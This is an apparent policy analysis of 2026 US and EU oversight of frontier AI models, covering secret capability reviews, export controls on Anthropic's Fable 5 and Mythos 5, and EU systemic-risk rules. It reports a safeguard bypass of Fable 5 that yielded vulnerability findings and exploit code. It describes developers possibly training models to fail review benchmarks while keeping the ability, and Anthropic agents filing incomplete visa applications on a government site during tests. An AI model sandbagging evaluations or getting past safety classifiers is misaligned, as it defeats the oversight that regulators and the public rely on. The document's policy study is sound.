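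OpenAI complied but objected in public. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quoted Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

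The complaint about defenders is only partly convincing. A staged release gives the defenders on the list a head start on patching, but with 20 partners, nearly every hospital and local bank would have had to wait along with the attackers. Those left out would have benefited only from patches the partners produced for software they all use.

OpenAI's own tests did not provide overwhelming evidence for restricting Sol. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI rated Sol below its Critical level for cybersecurity. But the company also wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Officials have not published their reasons, so it is unclear whether they found something OpenAI had not.

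The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the public got the models the next day, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls the series that includes Sol the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process. The whole delay fell between partner access and public release, the stage for which the order sets no time limit.

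On the day of the preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress, on the left, later reached much the same conclusion. Both infer pressure from the sequence of events, since no official is known to have threatened OpenAI. But OpenAI consented two weeks after the action against Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that other developers could comfortably refuse. Ropes & Gray had predicted a milder version of this problem, in which a voluntary scheme becomes the expected standard once most companies join and the rest face informal pressure.

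### Whether any model has the status

As of early December 2026, no model is publicly known to be a covered frontier model. GPT-5.6 was reviewed before the benchmark and threshold were due, so whatever officials decided about it that summer was probably not a finding under the finished process.

GPT-6 Astra is the most likely candidate for designation. In early September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted it for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. The submission shows only that OpenAI asked whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's own Critical rating and AISI's later results make it plausible that Astra met the threshold, but nobody outside the process knows where the threshold is.

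The silence is weak evidence either way, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement on cryptography that referred to frontier models from American companies, but The Paypers' account of it mentions no covered model.

Complete secrecy may be hard to maintain if officials help hospitals, banks and utilities get covered frontier models, as envisaged in the order. Thousands of organisations could qualify, and someone would have to tell them which product they were getting.

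### Arguments for and against secrecy

The best reason to classify the benchmark is that developers could train on a published one. If they did so by accident, scores would overstate a model's general skill. A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

Publishing a cyber benchmark might also reveal what the state can do. If the NSA based a task on a software flaw that it uses for spying, publishing the task would warn the targets. The threshold alone could help a foreign intelligence service guess which abilities the agency considers new. Semafor's columnist argues that the main value of the review is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

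The same column compares AI safety to aviation in the 1920s and suggests that officials have no mature standard to hide. That seems a better argument for publishing what exists, since outside experts are more likely to find mistakes in immature methods.

These reasons justify keeping the test tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the rest of the framework, including how long a review may last, how officials choose partners, and what a developer can do about a mistake. The White House chose not to classify the framework, so it presumably contains little that would help a foreign spy.

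Secrecy also favours large companies that officials have already briefed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small laboratory would have to decide whether to take part without reading the terms. On 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent its own letter.

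The choice of trusted partners is also a concern. De Mooy put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. The Center for American Progress notes that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the current rules give outsiders no way to check.

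#### The encryption comparison

De Mooy wants officials to publish specific thresholds for reviewing AI models, such as a list of automated cyber capabilities that trigger a review, much as encryption export rules specify bit lengths. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.

The comparison with encryption works better for procedure than for measurement. A company chooses the length of an encryption key when it designs a product, but it usually learns how well a model can hack only by testing the trained model. A public trigger would therefore have to rely on training compute, which is a poor guide to cyber ability, or on a public test.

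For example, officials could ask for a review of any model that completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, at least once in ten attempts. Developers could run a similar test to see whether their models were likely to trigger a review, while the NSA's classified tests would still decide the outcome. Some developers might train their models to score below the public test's threshold, and officials would have to replace the test as models improved. But the government would know at least as much about a developer that avoided review this way as it does about one that declines to take part today.

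#### Time limits, reasons and appeals

De Mooy also proposes a maximum length for reviews. Each would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. Officials would publish annual figures on how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided, and would promptly announce any restriction. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

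Most of this would take the government little effort and reveal nothing about its cyber tools. In the December statement on cryptography, the agencies published their conclusion about the threat without naming the systems affected. They could summarise the outcome of a model review in much the same way.

Her most debatable proposal would let a developer release its model if officials don't decide in time. This would stop officials from delaying a competitor's product indefinitely. The risk of a release without a decision is tolerable for closed models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so officials should have to make an explicit decision before the weights are released.

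#### Independent assessors

The NSA appears to both set the standard and decide who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this gives experts outside the agencies no chance to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

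These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for funding, so they could check classified tests without publishing them. They are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors, and the Federation lists their existing working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes but would be less able to resist a politically motivated decision.

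The Federation wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An electricity company could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over. This reform is the easiest to justify, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a list of qualifications for defenders.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

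The White House took a different approach to the summer's hacking incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the developer of Grok) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

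According to Crowell & Moring, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team has to check that these controls work and fix any problems. The accord set no deadlines for this work, but CNA reported that the companies agreed on several dates when they met administration officials on 3 December.

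| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety | By 31 December 2026 |
| The companies announce a process for internal controls, including controls on unexpected access to other systems | By 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls are in place | By 31 January 2027 |
| An independent committee of each company's board meets to review compliance | By 31 January 2027, as an aim |
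| The Super Intelligence Force reports to the President | 120 days from 4 October 2026, which is 1 February 2027 |

The accord fills two gaps in the June order by covering biology and chemistry and by applying to models during training. But it does not single out any model or set a threshold of danger. Each company hires its own auditor, and its board can decide how to respond to a bad report without telling the government. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the accord has no legal penalty for breaking them.

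On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its report is due one day after the last of the companies' January deadlines, so it will have very little time to consider whether the companies met them.

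Clayton has suggested that the voluntary approach may not last. In an October interview, he said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting for AI developers. Clayton cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat.

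Under a reporting rule, officials would learn about failures that happen before release, including in models that a developer never submits for review. But the rule would need a legal basis that the June order lacks. De Mooy notes that a president cannot create new mandatory duties by executive order alone and has to rely on powers Congress has already granted. One option would be the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023.

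## The export control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a release, so they turned to export law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. The Pentagon's supply-chain label in February concerned Anthropic and its limits on military use, not the danger of any model.

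### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

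Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located". This requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Reuters reported in the Miami Herald that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

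Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by its own account Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. So it disabled both models by midnight, though in theory it could have kept serving Americans and applied for licences for everyone else. It left its other models running.

After two weeks of talks, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But he reserved the right to adjust the requirements "should circumstances change", as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports.

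Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could vet each organisation on the list. Fable 5 was open to anyone, and its safety depended on the safeguards in dispute. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The disputed evidence

The dates and legal demands are well documented, because journalists have published or quoted Lutnick's letters and Anthropic has published its own account, but the government's technical case is not. Anthropic wrote that the first letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Six days later, Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that the government had still given no official explanation. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) still described the original concern as "undisclosed".

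Most of what is known about the bypass comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. That makes the report more credible but doesn't show how serious the finding was.

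Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentions a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It does not mention exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June. Anthropic may have learned of the code only later, since the government had given it only verbal evidence by 12 June. But the company had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so its first statement may have been incomplete.

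David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls only after the company refused.

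An unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), but said the other company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Mythos, not Fable. This may be loose wording, since both products use the same model. The official also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention a request to pause, so the claim that Anthropic refused one rests on Sacks and the unnamed official.

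Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order in Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

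Kessler's testimony is useful because he gave it publicly and under his own name, but his statement that an evaluation took place does not show what it found. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, the case for the order looks considerably weaker. But Anthropic had good reason to report CAISI's view in the most favourable terms.

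### What the bypass added

Neither side denied that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about whether the bypass mattered, which depends on its marginal risk, meaning how much more an attacker could do with it than with models already on the market.

In a partial test, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes an open letter in which security experts warned that the restriction would weaken American defenders without doing much to constrain adversaries.

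This comparison is good evidence that the specific flaws described in Amazon's report didn't justify an emergency order, though it would be stronger if an independent body had run it. Anthropic's post also gives no success rates or costs. Success rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

Anthropic's published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, which is the larger gap. A technique that gets a model to do easy cyber work might also get it to do difficult cyber work, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company says the bypass exposed none of these special abilities, but it doesn't describe an experiment designed to elicit them.

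Testers could have settled the question by giving Fable 5, with the bypass, tasks that Mythos 5 completes and widely available models usually fail. If Mythos 5 solved 40 of 50 such tasks and the best rival on the market solved 5, a score of 6 for Fable 5 would have shown that the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. A score of 30 would have shown that it put most of Mythos 5's skill within public reach, and the order would have been easy to defend. CAISI had the expertise to run such a test, and automated cyber tests can take days or less. Commerce has published no such result.

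Anthropic argues that many bypasses are harmless because it sets its classifiers to refuse some probably innocent requests as a safety margin. A minor bypass gets through only requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. The company classes every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

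Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic says the gap it closes was never dangerous.

To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for bypasses. The draft scale rates how far a bypass takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale would have made the June dispute between officials and Anthropic more specific. But the companies drafting it also sell the models it would score, so the government should do its own scoring and decide for itself which scores call for action.

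### How export law reached a chatbot

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence to show certain designs to an engineer from abroad. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, who count as US persons.

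The bureau usually controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that particular exports now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately and without public comment. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

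Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second is a regulation against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

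The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including British banks as well as Russian spy agencies, and the firm found no precedent for using this ground so broadly.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but the model's weights never leave the servers that run it. Many lawyers therefore doubt that Anthropic was exporting anything.

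The bureau's record supports them. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, in a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

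Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory could distil Fable 5 from its answers, so access might gradually give away the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. By the same reasoning, ordinary use of a chatbot should not count as a release just because a rival might distil it.

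The second reply is that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein takes this argument seriously. It would support controls on dangerous answers, but most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the legal dispute again depends on the missing test results.

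Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible on its face, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which provisions it relied on. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after the letter was published, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The second assessment is more persuasive because it deals with the provisions Lutnick actually used, both of which fit the order badly.

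The courts may never decide whether the order exceeded the department's authority. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, partly on that ground. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the restriction Legion had challenged.

#### Controls on model weights

Export law applies much more easily to model weights, because someone can copy the file and send it abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added model weights to the list of controlled items and limited chip exports by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled American innovation. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

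Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the administration had declined to enforce one set of controls on models and then introduced another. The new controls also reached much further. A control on weights would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected foreign staff at Anthropic, possibly including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

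Controls on model weights are also of little use once a developer has published the weights. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, which would probably include an open-weight model that anyone can download. The controls are better suited to stopping a company from sending a closed model's weights to a foreign buyer or data centre.

### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick's letter of 30 June went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He withdrew the controls on the basis of the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in the words that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the part of the letter that lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

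- detect and address security risks associated with the models proactively
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

These terms are loose, with no test that Anthropic must pass and no deadline. The agreement on releases goes furthest, because it extends beyond the two models in the order to all their future successors.

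Anthropic published a more specific list of commitments the same day. For models that significantly advance national security capabilities, it will give officials early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It will also share its threat intelligence reports before publication and provide computing power for government research.

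It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the department. The new classifier had reduced whatever risk the bypass posed, but officials had also obtained cooperation they wanted for other reasons. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's statement on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is awkward because the administration's own executive order disclaims mandatory preclearance.

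### The order as a designation

The June order was in effect a designation, though Commerce never called it one. Officials singled out two models as too dangerous for general export and attached a legal duty to them. The order took effect within hours, carried criminal penalties and ended after 18 days. No other American procedure for frontier models can be used so quickly against an unwilling developer.

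Acting quickly is valuable if a bypass might unlock the abilities of the world's best hacking model. Officials could not know on 12 June how far Amazon's technique would go, and every day of testing would have left Fable 5 available to attackers. A short interruption also gives defenders time to prepare. If the government did ask Anthropic for a voluntary pause first, as Sacks and the unnamed official said, it had tried a milder option. These reasons would easily justify a pause of several days for testing, but they are less convincing for 18 days without a published finding.

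R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of goods with serial numbers. This is a serious problem for controlling open-weight models, but it is a weak objection to the order, because a company can cut off access to a hosted model at its servers, as Anthropic's shutdown showed.

A better objection is that export law restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with the danger. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a Canadian hospital. The order kept the model from American attackers only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

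The lack of published criteria is an even bigger problem. Anthropic claimed that a standard of recalling models over a narrow bypass would halt nearly every new release in the industry. This is probably right, since AISI's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But nobody outside the government knows whether that was the standard. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

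Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, and Fable 5 did share its underlying model with the most capable hacking system then available. A published threshold would have let officials show that they would treat OpenAI or Google the same way.

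House members of both parties described the order as a significant new use of export powers in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment. Kessler gave a partial answer in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in Executive Order 14409. His statement makes it very hard to describe the June process as purely voluntary.

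The order may also have damaged trust abroad. Lawfare noted that the Japanese laboratory Sakana afterwards advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, had seen the same pattern with satellites, encryption and semiconductors, where strict American controls encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. But in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he gives equal weight to the danger that loose controls let adversaries obtain the technology. He also doubts that any technical fix will be permanent.

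The appeal process was also weak, because under the Export Administration Regulations a company's appeal against the bureau's actions goes to the under secretary who heads the bureau, in this case Kessler. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating privately with officials, which is easier for a company that the government already knows well and whose products it wants defenders to use. A small laboratory with one good model might have gone out of business while it waited.

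On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. Congress could keep an emergency power like the one Lutnick used but make each order expire after, say, ten days unless officials give the developer written reasons and a comparison with models already available. Ten days would have been enough time in June for CAISI to test whether the bypass gave access to anything that only Mythos 5 could do.

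## How the European Union designates models with systemic risk

The European Union published its criteria for AI models with systemic risk two years before anyone could enforce them. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out how a general-purpose model enters this category, how its developer can object, and when the developer can ask the European Commission to reconsider. Anthropic had no comparable text when Lutnick's letter arrived in June 2026. But the European rules leave a lot to officials' judgement, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used the most difficult parts.

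### Two routes into the category

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with less compute also qualifies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, show that it is among the most capable. The Commission can add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that it adopts. Article 51 sets no minimum benchmark score, so a developer whose model is below the compute threshold has to judge whether the model is capable enough to qualify.

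The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that helps with enforcement. It can base its decision on how widely people use the model. In a question-and-answer page, the Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others "that have an equivalent impact", so a less advanced model with a very large number of customers could in principle qualify.

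### Notification, objection and review

In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets deadlines for the provider but few for the Commission.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that the model has high-impact capabilities | Provider | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will |
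| Argue that the model poses no systemic risk | Provider | With the notification |
| Accept or reject the argument | Commission | None |
| Designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert | Commission | None |
| Request reassessment of a designation | Provider | At least six months after the designation, or after the Commission last confirmed it |
| Publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current | Commission | No date for the first list |

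A provider may have to notify the Commission before the model exists because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers allocate computing power in advance. Under the Commission's assumptions about speed and efficiency, a company that books 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days can expect to perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would have two weeks from when it knows this to notify the Commission.

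To avoid the classification, the provider has to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument has to be based on the model's capabilities. For example, if a company trains inefficiently and uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that performs no better than rivals trained with a quarter as much, it could submit benchmark results showing this. A company that relied on the quality of its filters would have a much weaker case.

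This is harder if the arguments must accompany a notification sent before training, because the provider then has no finished model to test and can offer only forecasts, perhaps based on smaller models.

Article 52 gives providers a right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated their models using the criteria in Annex XIII. A provider whose model passed the compute threshold and whose objection failed has no such right. Since a model's training compute never falls, that provider may have to wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

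### The criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission designates a model itself, it must consider seven criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces their official wording. The Act does not specify what would satisfy each criterion, so the examples in the right-hand column are only illustrations.

| Criterion | Evidence that would support a designation |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Developer records or a published file of weights showing a size close to that of leading models |
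| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Trillions of tokens, or rare and valuable data such as detailed records of successful break-ins |
| (c) Training compute, or a proxy such as cost, time or energy | Chip bookings, cloud bills or electricity use that point to a total just under 10²⁵ FLOP |
| (d) Types of input and output | An ability to combine text, images and code, or to work with sensitive material such as biological sequences |
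| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Success at long, dangerous tasks without human help or extra training |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, at which point the Act presumes a high impact |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Account figures in the millions |

For an ordinary language model, criteria (a), (b) and (c) overlap heavily, because compute depends on the numbers of parameters and tokens. A model well below the compute threshold will usually be unremarkable on all three, so the Commission would have to justify designating it mainly by its test results and number of users.

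Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) object in *Catastrophic Liability* that it is unclear what would lead the Commission to find high-impact capabilities, apart from the number of business users and the number of parameters. The annex gives no figure for parameters, so that criterion is unclear too. Ten thousand business users is a low threshold in a market with tens of millions of businesses, and passing it creates a presumption only about reach. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, but the annex doesn't say how to weight them, so officials could reasonably reach different results from the same evidence.

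### A hypothetical model below the threshold

Suppose a European start-up trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 72% of the 10²⁵ threshold. With its filters off, the model takes over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. A version of Claude Mythos Preview did the same in May 2026. The start-up's model has 4,000 business customers in the EU and is average at mathematics, science and languages.

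The compute presumption does not apply, but the start-up still has to consider whether its cyber results amount to high-impact capabilities, because if they do, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can point out that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much harder network every time, and it decides not to notify.

The Commission might hear about the model from a worried employee or customer. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model). The scientific panel could also send an alert if it suspected a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Officials could then request the start-up's test results and, if these were insufficient, evaluate the model themselves.

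Under Annex XIII, the start-up's size, data and compute would give little support for designation, and it would have too few customers to trigger the presumption about reach. The Commission would therefore have to rely entirely on the evaluations, and the outcome would depend on what the model has to be equivalent to. If the Commission must show all-round ability at the level of the best models, it would probably lose. It would have a good argument if frontier-level skill at one dangerous task is enough, at least if it can explain away GPT-6.2 Astra's better results.

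The Act does not settle this. Under Recital 111, thresholds should predict generality as well as capability and risk, which supports the start-up's position. The purpose of the rules supports the Commission's, since a model that breaks into hospital computer systems is just as dangerous if it is bad at chemistry.

Article 52 has no special objection stage for a designation of this kind. The start-up would rely on its general right under EU law to be heard before an adverse decision, and on the EU's courts afterwards. If the Commission designated the model on 1 March 2027, the start-up could request reassessment from 1 September. It would need objective, detailed and new reasons, for example that several open-weight models had since become equally good at hacking. The Commission must take the request into account but may decide not to reassess. If it reassessed and confirmed the designation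 on 1 November, the start-up could not make another request until 1 May 2028.

### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Article 51 covers a model that meets "any" of its conditions, which suggests that high-impact capabilities alone are enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also pose systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the Act would cover an advanced model even if near-perfect guardrails stopped it from doing harm.

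The objection procedure partly supports the view that high-impact capabilities alone do not establish systemic risk, because a provider can accept that its model has these capabilities and still argue that it poses no such risk. But the provider has to prove this, and the argument can succeed only "exceptionally". The most natural reading is that high-impact capabilities are enough unless the provider shows otherwise. The example of guardrails also fits badly with the guidelines, which focus on arguments about capabilities.

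#### What makes a risk "specific"

Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations of that word:

- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be new. This would exclude almost everything, because older models already pose such risks to some degree.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
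- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would bring in harms from ordinary text generation, such as false statements and discrimination.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that comparing risk levels fits the law best. This approach matches the Act's general definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond generic skills such as writing text.

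Under this interpretation, systemic risk is a form of marginal risk. If older models give an attacker a 10% chance of completing some attack and the most advanced models give a 40% chance, the risk is specific to the advanced models. If every model gives a 40% chance, the risk is no longer specific to them, even though the total danger to the public is greater. The test is useful for deciding where a restriction would help, but "systemic risk" is a misleading name for what it measures.

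The definition also requires a significant impact on "the Union market". A narrow reading of this phrase could exclude harm to people's rights that costs businesses little. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of how the EU's market works. The choice of reading matters less for weapons and cyberattacks, because an attack large enough to worry a government would almost certainly disrupt the market too.

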